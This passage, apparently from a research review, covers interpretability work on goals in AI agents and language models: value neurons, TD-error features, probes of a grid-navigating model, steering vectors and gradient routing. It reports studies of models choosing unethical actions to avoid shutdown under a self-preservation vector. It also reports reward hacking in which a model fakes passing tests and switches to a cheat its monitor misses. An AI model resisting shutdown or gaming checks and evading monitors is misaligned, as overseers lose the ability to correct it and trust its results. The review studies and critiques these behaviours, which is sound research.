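The researchers mostly tested the probe before the model began its answer. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer correctly higher than one it gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, while question length alone averaged 0.62. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the researchers used the amount of pruning that gave the best result. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both sets.

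So before the model starts answering, these neurons contain only modest information about success, and some of that may only reflect that long questions are hard. By the end of the answer, when the probe can use everything the model has worked out, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

### What happens without them

Xu and colleagues then tested a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that had been trained with reinforcement learning. They set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and gave the model 500 mathematics problems. They did this separately for four layers, and accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, a drop of 54.9 percentage points. In one layer it fell to 1.2%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and removing neurons chosen by Wanda, the more demanding control, lowered it by 9.4.

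In one of these layers, they also compared reasoning with the recall of facts:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. Another explanation is that reasoning takes more steps than recalling a fact. If the ablation gave every line of an answer a 5% chance of a serious mistake, a one-line answer would be right 95% of the time, but a 20-line solution would be free of mistakes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Asking the model for long answers that need little reasoning, such as a detailed account of a familiar event, would help distinguish these explanations.

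Xu and colleagues also mention that some of the neurons may matter because their activations are unusually large. Models like this one rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it, so removing one very large number changes all the others. For example, if four neurons have activations of 100, 2, 2 and 2, their root mean square is about 50, and dividing by it turns each 2 into 0.04. Setting the 100 to zero first lowers the root mean square to 1.7, so each 2 becomes about 1.15, nearly 30 times as large. The ablation would disrupt the layer even if the large neuron had nothing to do with reward.

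In one layer, the team tried four existing methods for finding neurons with very large activations or other unusual properties. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons in that layer. This makes the explanation less likely there, but the largest drop, to 1.2%, was in a different layer. Setting the neurons to their average values instead of zero would be a better test, because it would keep the size of the hidden state about the same.

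The researchers consider all this evidence preliminary. They say an independent replication by Nell Watson, who registered her plan in advance, improved their understanding of the results.

### Signals of progress

To find dopamine neurons, the team divided the model's answers into paragraphs. They had the model complete each answer many times from the end of every paragraph and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. The TD error was the change in value from one paragraph to the next. They kept only the changes larger than 0.3 and trained a second probe to predict them.

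Again, a small share of the neurons was enough. In the paper's examples, one neuron's activity peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But the predictions were fairly weak overall. In the 7-billion-weight model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers.

The probe is still useful for choosing between candidate paragraphs. The researchers had three models write four candidates for each paragraph, and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3% with this method, 66.1% when the program chose at random, and 67.3% when it used the model's stated confidence in being right.

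In this experiment, part of the search for a correct answer happens outside the model. The probe estimates which paragraph is the most promising, and the researchers' program acts on that estimate. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses these neurons to choose its next paragraph when it runs without the program.

### Predicting success and pursuing it

The names "value" and "dopamine" can suggest more about these neurons than the evidence supports. Xu and colleagues describe the comparison with the brain as an analogy. The value neurons predict whether an answer will be correct. Removing them damages the model's reasoning, but so would removing neurons it needs to keep track of an equation. Neither result shows that these neurons make the model work towards correct answers.

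These neurons also exist before the model has had any reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the original Qwen model with two versions trained on rewards. Of the neurons in the top 1% for either the original or a trained version, about 28% were in both sets, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. A model that only predicts text could use information about whether a solution is going well, since a solution that has gone wrong is likely to continue differently. The overlap could also arise simply because models with the same origin probably have large activations in the same places.

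Asking the model for a plausible wrong answer, as a teacher writing a multiple-choice test might, would be a good way to find out whether the neurons track its goal. As the model completes a convincing mistake, the neurons' estimate should fall if they track correctness and rise if they track success at whatever the model is currently trying to do. A rise would not show that the model uses the estimate. To test that, researchers could raise or lower the neurons' activity partway through a solution and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to start again.

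### Temporal-difference errors in a simple game

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found similar signals when a model had to learn from rewards within its prompt. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a text game with two choices per round. The first choice, left or right, led to a state called Apple or Orange and always earned 0. The second, also left or right, earned a reward that depended on the state. So the first choice mattered only as a means to the second, like fetching a key.

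Llama played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It did better than chance and often found the best strategy, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights did not improve. The researchers fitted several formulas to its choices. A formula based on TD errors fitted better than one based only on immediate rewards, which suggests that Llama took account of where the first choice led.

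The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers and looked for features that rose and fell with the TD error, the best of which had a correlation of 0.58. When the researchers changed the rewards partway through a run, or changed which choice led to which state, this feature jumped much as the TD error did. Switching it off made Llama play worse and less consistently with learning from TD errors.

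As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with the TD error. This did not make Llama's play less consistent with the formula. However, a feature that is never active during the game would also have a correlation near zero, and switching it off would change nothing. A fairer control would be a feature that is about as active as the TD-error feature but tracks something else.

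This study comes closer to instrumental goals than the work on value neurons, because the value of the first choice depends entirely on what it leads to. But its other experiments give us reason to be careful about treating such features as goals. In one, Llama read a record of another agent's moves through a 5-by-5 grid and predicted what that agent would do next. Demircan and colleagues found features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the other agent's TD errors, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions worse. Llama apparently represented how well things were going for the other agent, and was not itself trying to reach the goal.

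Another experiment involved no reward. Llama read a sequence of names produced by a random walk through a network of points and predicted the next name. The researchers again found features resembling TD errors, this time for predictions about which points would come up later. TD errors are useful for learning to predict many things besides reward.

### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific information than expected reward. Besides testing GPT-OSS-20B with useless keys, they trained probes to read its map of the grid, its planned moves and its distance from the goal. The model received the grid as text, with one token per square. The grids used for the probes had no keys or doors, so the probes don't show whether the model represents a key as a means to an end.

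The researchers read the hidden states at the last few tokens before the model began its reasoning. These tokens are formatting markers that are the same in every prompt, so if a probe can decode information about the grid from their hidden states, the network must have carried it there from earlier in the prompt.

A probe predicted what was in each square from the hidden state and the square's coordinates. A two-layer probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. It usually identified the goal and the model's own position, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best guess for each of these two locations was less than two squares off on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. It was worse at locating walls.

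A linear probe managed only 39.1% on the 11-by-11 grids, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The design of the probe gives a simpler explanation. A linear probe adds one contribution from the hidden state to another from the coordinates:

score for "goal" at (x, y) = w·h + ax + by + c

In any one grid, the hidden state h adds the same amount to the score of every square, so the probe ranks the squares in the same order in every grid. It therefore can't locate a goal that moves, however simply the model encodes the goal's position. Training a separate linear probe for each square would avoid this problem.

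### Acting on an inaccurate map

The maps the probe decoded were often slightly wrong, so the team asked whether these errors could explain the model's mistakes. A move that looks foolish on the real grid may be sensible if the model has misjudged where the goal is. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers therefore think that many of the model's failures come from a poor representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

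That may be so, but we need to know how often an unrelated map would also make a wrong move look right. On an open grid, two of the four moves are usually correct. For example, if the goal is up and to the right, both "up" and "right" are correct. Checking the same moves against maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the 57.9% is coincidence. The model's moves were also right more often on the real grid than on the decoded map, which suggests that the model had better information than the probe could extract.

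To look for plans, the researchers trained another probe to predict the next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. For longer plans, the probe did better before the reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the wider route to representing the next move.

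They compare these figures with random guessing, which would get all five moves right 0.1% of the time. But real routes often go straight for several squares. If each move repeated the previous one 70% of the time (an invented figure), guessing the same move five times would be right about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The evidence for the next move is therefore stronger than the evidence for a plan of five moves.

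Distance to the goal is the closest thing here to a value estimate, since a shorter distance means the model is nearer to success. The best probe's estimate of this distance was off by 2.67 steps on average. Some of its accuracy may come from grid size, because larger grids tend to have longer routes. A prediction based on grid size alone would be a useful baseline, as would one based on question length for value neurons.

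### Copying in another goal

The team also tested whether the model uses this information. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or of the model, chosen so that no move was right in both. They copied activations from one grid into the model's run on the other, at the tokens for the grid or at the formatting markers. Copying them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them in every layer at once did.

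The replacement worked in every layer only at the tokens for the grid or at the token immediately before the model's move. Neither result is much evidence of where the model represents its goal, because replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, and replacing everything at the last token before the move is almost the same as replacing the move.

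The failures are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers. The failures may also occur because the model writes out its reasoning before it moves. If that text already includes the decision to go right, later layers can get the direction from it, whatever the researchers do to one layer at the markers. Making the model answer without reasoning would prevent this.

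A language model also allows a test that was impossible with the maze agents. Researchers could show it the same grid with two objects and change only the instruction about which one to reach. Probes for the map should give the same result both times, while a representation of the goal should change. If copying the changed activations from one run into the other also redirected the model, those activations would be a good candidate for the representation of its goal.

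### A direction for self-preservation

Other researchers start with a drive that worries them and look for a direction that strengthens or weakens it. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for self-preservation in *Survive at All Costs*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI faces shutdown, for example because a more efficient system has come onto the market. The model must choose between an ethical action that may lead to its shutdown and an unethical one that keeps it running.

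To get the direction, they had models answer questions under instructions to show self-preservation and under instructions to show the opposite. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended attitude. The difference between the average activations for the two groups is what they call a persona vector. They added multiples of this vector to three small models as the models responded to the scenarios:

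| Multiple of the vector | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 32.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% |

The figures are the shares of scenarios in which the model chose the unethical action. The effect on Qwen is large in both directions, unlike the effects of the cheese and corner vectors on the mouse. The effects on the other two models are small. In 1,000 scenarios, Llama's increase from 3.7% to 4.8% would be 11 more unethical choices.

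Strong steering also damaged the outputs. Qwen repeated itself endlessly in more than 30% of its responses at +3 and more than 60% at +4. The repetition probably explains why the share of unethical choices falls from +3 to +4, since a response that never ends may never reach a choice.

The vector clearly changes Qwen's choices, but it isn't clear that it changes a goal of surviving. In every scenario the action that preserves the AI is also the unethical one, so a vector that made the model care less about ethics would have the same effect. The vector could also work by making survival a more prominent topic in the model's reasoning. Two more kinds of scenario would help: ones where the AI could survive without harming anyone, and ones where the unethical action would bring some benefit other than survival. A vector for self-preservation should affect choices in the first kind and have little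 effect in the second.

### Survival as a means

Even if the vector represents self-preservation, the model might value survival for its own sake or as a means to something else. In a different experiment that bears on this, Lu and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenarios saying that the model's mission was the most important thing and that the model could no longer help anyone once it was shut down. Qwen's unethical choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, more than with any amount of steering. The other two models' rates rose less, from 4.1% to 9.9% and from 6.3% to 14.1%.

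The paragraph presents survival as a means to completing the mission, so the result suggests that Qwen's choices depend partly on what survival is useful for. But the paragraph also pressures the model in other ways, including by describing a shut-down model as useless. A test equivalent to removing the chests from the keys maze would keep the paragraph about the mission and add that a successor will carry it out equally well. If the model treats survival as a means, it should then mostly accept being shut down.

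Researchers could run the same test with the vector. If adding the vector still made the model resist shutdown when a successor was ready, it would be acting more like a final goal or a habit than an instrumental goal.

The prompts used to produce a vector can also mix means and ends. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a prompt for survival describes a model that wants to stay alive "above all else", which makes survival a final goal. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a prompt for power-seeking describes someone who seeks power because they believe it is necessary for meaningful objectives, which makes power a means. The opposing prompt describes someone who values humility and thinks that too much power leads to harm. The two characters differ in both their beliefs about power and how much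 they want it, and subtracting one set of activations from the other can't separate these differences.

The scoring method can also hide the distinction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) has another model rate written answers from 0 to 10 for the willingness they show to gain or keep power, whatever the stated motive. A high score could come from an answer in which the model treats power as an end or from one in which it seeks a position of authority to fix a specific problem. The ratings also cover only what the model writes about power, so they don't measure whether it would seek power in a task where that took several steps.

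### Training a model to seek an emoji

With these drives, researchers don't know beforehand whether the model has the goal they are looking for. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) avoided this problem in *How's it going* by training language models to pursue something new. The models moved through a maze of emoji. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index earned a punishment, and reaching a receipt earned neither. The researchers chose these emoji because none has strong good or bad associations.

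After training, the team averaged the activations for moves that led to the ruler and for moves that led to the card index, and turned each average into a vector by subtracting the activations for other moves. Adding these vectors to the models during unrelated tasks changed how positive the models sounded, how confident they were, how often they went back to correct themselves and how often they refused requests. The vectors also tracked whether the models' answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions were correct, even when the team compared only answers with similar confidence.

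Steering also had the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, so the direction must have existed before the rewards. The researchers got the same effects again when they repeated the training with the rewarded and punished emoji swapped, so the vectors can't simply represent rulers.

Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis, meaning that it makes a model behave as if things were going well or badly for its goals. They make no claim about consciousness or experience. The value neurons seem to track something similar, and the changes in how often the models went back to correct themselves suggest that such a signal can influence what a model does next. But the signal isn't itself a goal, and it can show how well things are going without showing what the model is trying to achieve.

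Han doubts that the trained models prefer the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though he says the team didn't study this rigorously. If he is right, the training may have taught the models to go to the ruler in this maze without giving them a general preference for rulers.

The swapped emoji could also help find the part of the activations specific to the goal. Suppose one model learns to seek the ruler and another, starting from the same weights, learns to seek the card index. In each, the vector for rewarded moves might combine a general signal of success with a signal for the emoji. Subtracting the first model's vector from the second's would remove most of the general signal. If adding the remainder made the first model go to the card index and still avoid walls, that would be evidence of a direction for choosing between goals.

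Researchers could extend this to instrumental goals by having the ruler earn nothing by itself but open the way to a second emoji that does. They could then tell the model in its prompt that the way is already open. A neuron that represents the ruler as a means to the second emoji should become less active, even though the ruler is still in the maze.

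## Can one goal be favoured over another without harming the agent?

An edit that stops an agent from collecting surplus keys is useful only if the agent still collects the keys it needs. Here is a constructed example. A level has six keys and three chests, and each visit to a key or chest takes five steps. The discount is 0.99 a step, and for simplicity a reward on step n counts for 0.99ⁿ. (The formula for the return uses one factor of 0.99 fewer, which would raise every figure by about 1%.)

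An agent that collects all the keys first spends 30 steps on them and opens the chests on steps 35, 40 and 45:

0.99³⁵ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 2.01

Now suppose a researcher lowers the pull of keys until a chest wins whenever the agent holds a key. The agent then alternates between keys and chests, and opens the chests on steps 10, 20 and 30:

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ ≈ 2.46

Weakening the pull of keys raised the agent's return by 22%, but weakening it further made the return collapse. If the researcher removes the pull entirely, the agent never picks up a key, so it can't open any chests and scores 0. The edit therefore has to keep the agent drawn to keys but change when it is drawn to them.

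A final goal is easier to tune than an instrumental one. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple and every orange, and its designers decide they care less about oranges. They can halve the pull of oranges on the agent. This change is reasonable in every level, because an orange's worth to the designers doesn't depend on what else the level contains. Even if they remove the pull of oranges entirely, the agent still collects apples.

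What a key is worth depends on the rest of the level:

worth of a key = value with the key − value without it

This is large when the agent has no key and a chest is close, and zero when the agent already has a key for every chest, so no fixed strength is right everywhere. For example, a level might have one key 5 steps from the start, a second key beside it, one step off the path, and two chests 20 steps further on, one behind the other. An agent that takes both keys first opens the chests on steps 27 and 28, for a return of 1.52. The edited agent from the first example heads for a chest as soon as it has a key, so it opens them on steps 25 and 68, for a return of 1.28.

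The example also assumes that chests attract the agent only when it has a key. If they attract it just as much when it has none, making keys less attractive than chests will send the agent to locked chests it cannot open. A researcher who counted only surplus keys would call this edit a success. The edit should instead be judged by how many chests the agent opens, both in levels where keys are scarce and in levels where they are plentiful.

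### What each kind of edit needs and damages

| Edit | What it needs | How precisely it acts | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling or clamping a neuron | A neuron or channel tied to keys | The same change in every scene | Whatever else the neuron represents, perhaps including where the keys are |
| Adding a steering vector | Scenes or runs that differ in the goal | The same push in every scene | Almost any behaviour, if the push is too strong |
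| Changing a few weights | A retrained copy of the agent | The effect can depend on the scene | Skills that use the same weights |
| Retraining on better data | Levels in which surplus keys waste time | The agent can learn when keys are useful | Hard to predict, because every weight can change |

Scaling a neuron and adding a vector are quick to try and easy to undo, but neither includes a rule for when keys matter. A researcher could write a program that switches the edit on only while the agent holds a key. This would work in a maze, but the program would then do the part of the task that the agent failed to learn.

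An edit can also set its own strength. When Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edits to a language model's attention heads, they used edits of roughly this form:

a′ = a + (w · a) × v

The vector v is the direction of the push, as in ordinary steering. Its strength, w · a, is a weighted sum of the current activations, so it changes from one input to the next. In the maze agent, w could pick up the signal that the agent is holding a key, and the edit would then weaken the pull of keys only when the agent has one. Wang and Veitch's edits made the model far more truthful than the standard fixed vectors did, and made it less uninformative. They trained both the direction and the strength, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from varying the strength. But the result suggests that a weak effect from a standard steering vector is poor evidence that steering can't work at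 that location.

Steering vectors also tend to have side effects at the strengths where they work best. The self-preservation vector changed Qwen's choices most at a strength that often made the model repeat itself endlessly. The vectors from the emoji maze also affected refusals, which are unrelated to rulers.

Retraining is the most direct way to teach an agent when a key is useful. A small share of corrective levels was enough for the coin agent, but the keys agent needed many more. Someone also has to know beforehand which situations the training levels left out, and the reward has to be correct in those situations. Weight grafting has the same requirements because it starts from a retrained agent, but it leaves most of the original weights unchanged, so it can do less damage.

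### Does finding a goal show where to edit it?

All the edits except full retraining need a location. Experiments on facts in language models suggest that the place where the network represents a goal can be the wrong place to edit it.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested it on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, knew. The researchers took a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. A layer's tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

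effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

Next they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing effect should have added more if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, because the edits would then have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect.

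This increase is tiny partly because the edits' average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, in which success varied more, and the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

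Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the answer depends on which parts of the model researchers locate. Tracing measures effects on the model's answer, so it tends to find the parts that turn a retrieved fact into words. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then retrained only those layers so that the model would name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

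These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits in other places, and they were harder to reverse. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes, the models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts about the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by tracing. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using tracing, so those edits had mostly changed the models' outputs rather than the facts stored in them.

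In a maze agent, one part of the network might similarly work out whether a key is useful, while another part uses the result to choose the agent's steps. Editing the second part could stop the agent from walking to keys while the rest of the network still represented them as valuable.

The components that matter for a task can also change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked these components in two language models while training the models on the task, and found that they changed considerably, especially in the attention layers. In one test, the researchers retrained only the 800 components they had identified as important for arithmetic. This worked better than retraining the whole model, but no better than retraining 800 components chosen at random.

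Locating the components helped slightly more with erasing knowledge than with erasing a skill. After the researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of biology, it got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong if they had retrained the located components and 71.6% if they had retrained random ones. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. It isn't clear whether an agent's goal would behave more like knowledge or a skill.

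Chen and colleagues got better results when they first retrained the whole model, located the important components in that retrained model, and then retrained only those components in the original. In weight grafting, the weights are also chosen using a retrained network. This may be one reason grafts redirected the Craftax agent but steering vectors based on probes of the original agent did not.

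### Could the agent find another way?

Editing a subgoal may not work for long if the agent can plan. Such an agent seeks a key because it seeks what is in the chest, and lowering its interest in the key does not remove that reason. Its planning may lead it back to the key or to another way of opening the chest.

The objection is weaker for an agent that runs on reflexes. While its weights are fixed, nothing in the agent can restore a pull that someone has removed, but the training algorithm can restore it if training continues. If a researcher edits the actor but not the critic, the critic will still estimate a much higher value with a key than without one, so the algorithm will keep reinforcing steps onto keys.

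Among game-playing agents, the Sokoban agents are the best test of the objection because they plan. When Bush and colleagues wrote "never" along a short route, the agent usually reached the same result by the long one. The agent also usually went back to a better plan once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing bad pushes. In both cases the agent kept its final goal and changed its means. But each edit affected only one plan in one level, so these results don't show what would happen if someone permanently weakened a preference.

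Training provides clearer evidence. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the code to test it, and got the full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle.

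The researchers used a monitor that detected only the first way of cheating, and penalised the model for every cheat it caught. The model stopped returning tests that always pass and learned to delete the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of its attempts. The penalty had blocked one way of getting the reward without removing the reason to cheat. The model found the second method through further training and may not have planned to, but a model that does plan would have the same reason to look for another method.

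A similar experiment could show whether a maze agent would use planning to resume collecting keys. A researcher could weaken the agent's attraction to keys until it sometimes leaves them behind, and then add more chests. An agent that plans should return to fetching keys as more chests depend on them, while one with only a weakened reflex should keep ignoring about as many keys as before.

### Changing what resembles the goal

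In one kind of agent, researchers have redirected the means and left the final goal alone. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied agents that receive no reward from their environment, only a single goal state to reach. The agent learns a list of numbers, ψ, for every state, and training makes the lists of states that tend to follow one another more alike. It then prefers actions that should lead to states resembling the goal g:

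probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g) / τ)

Here φ(s, a) represents taking the action in that state, and τ sets how random the choice is. Under an assumption about what the training achieves, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the agent in effect maximises

ψ(s₀) · ψ(g) + γ ψ(s₁) · ψ(g) + γ² ψ(s₂) · ψ(g) + …

This has the same form as the return, but with resemblance to the goal in place of reward. At the start of training, nearly every state resembles the goal. States the agent visits without finding the goal gradually lose this resemblance, so the agent moves on to new places. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path gain resemblance, and the agent keeps using that path.

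The researchers tested this account by overwriting representations in a maze with four rooms. When they gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often. It often detoured to the patch even in runs where it later reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's representation, the agent avoided that room during and after training and found another way to the goal.

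The edit made one route unattractive, and the agent used its own abilities to find another, which was useful in this case. It also helped that the algorithm computes its moves from these representations by design, so the researchers knew where to intervene. In an ordinary network, they would have had to work out where to intervene first.

Bastankhah and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They show the effects as maps of where the agent went, so it is hard to tell how many extra steps or failed runs the edit caused. The edit also acts on places instead of objects, like the clamping in Heist, and it depends on the agent having another route. If the room had contained the only key to the goal, an agent that avoided the room completely would have been as stuck as the agent with no pull towards keys.

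### Deciding in advance where a goal will go

Another approach is to choose the location of a goal before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Training works by calculating a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the network's errors. In simplified form, gradient routing multiplies it by a mask:

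change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for the weights that should learn from a given example and 0 for the others.

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the training program could detect which object it had reached in only some episodes. The agent had one module for each object and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the program detected that the agent had reached the diamond, it updated only the diamond module and trained the gate to use it. It did the same with the ghost module when it detected that the agent had reached the ghost. In all other episodes, it trained the whole network as usual.

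After training, the researchers used the diamond module alone. When the program had seen the outcome in 5% of episodes, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. Simply penalising the agent for the ghosts the program saw worked badly, because the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the program could see them and to seek nearby ghosts when it couldn't.

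The diamond and the ghost are separate final goals, and the agent doesn't need one to reach the other. A maze agent, however, needs keys to open chests, so if it had one module for keys and one for chests, switching off the key module would reduce its return to 0. It would be better to override the gate so that the key module runs when the inventory is empty and the chest module runs otherwise. In the level with six keys and three chests, this would give a return of 2.46. The agent would seek keys at different times but keep all its skill at reaching them.

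Collecting surplus keys would be harder to separate from collecting useful ones with routing, which divides behaviours according to the training examples that teach them. The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues never saw a surplus key in training. It learned to collect them from the same steps that taught it to collect useful keys, so there were no separate examples to route elsewhere.

The method can also harm a model's general performance. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons in a language model with 0.7 billion weights, then removed those neurons. The model became much worse at predicting both ordinary text and text about biology. Brief retraining restored most of its ability to predict ordinary text, but it remained noticeably worse at biology even after retraining on two biology texts.

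Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage with a version that masks the changes to weights directly. They also switched off the removable part during some of the training on ordinary text, so that the model learned to work without that part. When they used this to confine biology knowledge to the removable part of a model trained on Wikipedia, learning about other subjects took 6% more computation. The removal was hard to undo, as the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to models made of many small expert networks, and hides the removable experts whenever the model trains on general text.

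These methods act while a network is forming its concepts. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, a member of the team doubted that retraining a finished model could achieve the team's more ambitious aims, because the model's representations are already established by then. Ward and colleagues, including two developers of gradient routing, partly addressed this doubt by adding two sets of new neurons to a finished model, one to keep and one to remove later. When the monitor caught the model cheating at the number puzzle, training updated only the removable neurons; otherwise, it updated both sets.

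Before the researchers removed those neurons, the model cheated with fake tests in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the model they had started from. When the researchers trained both sets of neurons on every attempt, removing one set left the model cheating about 22% of the time. They also added a steering vector for cheating during training and removed it at the end, which reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and left the model worse at the puzzles.

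Unlike the penalty, routing didn't push the model towards cheats that the monitor would miss. The monitor never changed the reward, so the model could keep using fake tests throughout training and had little to gain from finding another way to cheat. The reward still favours cheating, however, so a model trained on it further after losing those neurons could presumably learn to cheat again.

Ward and colleagues report that the method often leaves the model worse at the intended task than a penalty would. Sometimes the model only cheats during training, so it never practises the task. Useful skills can also end up in the neurons that the researchers later remove. To prevent this, they gave the model extra training with those neurons switched off. Without that training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments.

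Losing useful skills would be the main danger for an agent that needs keys. If its ability to fetch them ended up partly in the removable neurons, removing those neurons would stop it from collecting the keys it needs as well as surplus ones. To prevent this, the agent would have to practise with those neurons switched off, in levels where it must fetch keys before it can open the chests.
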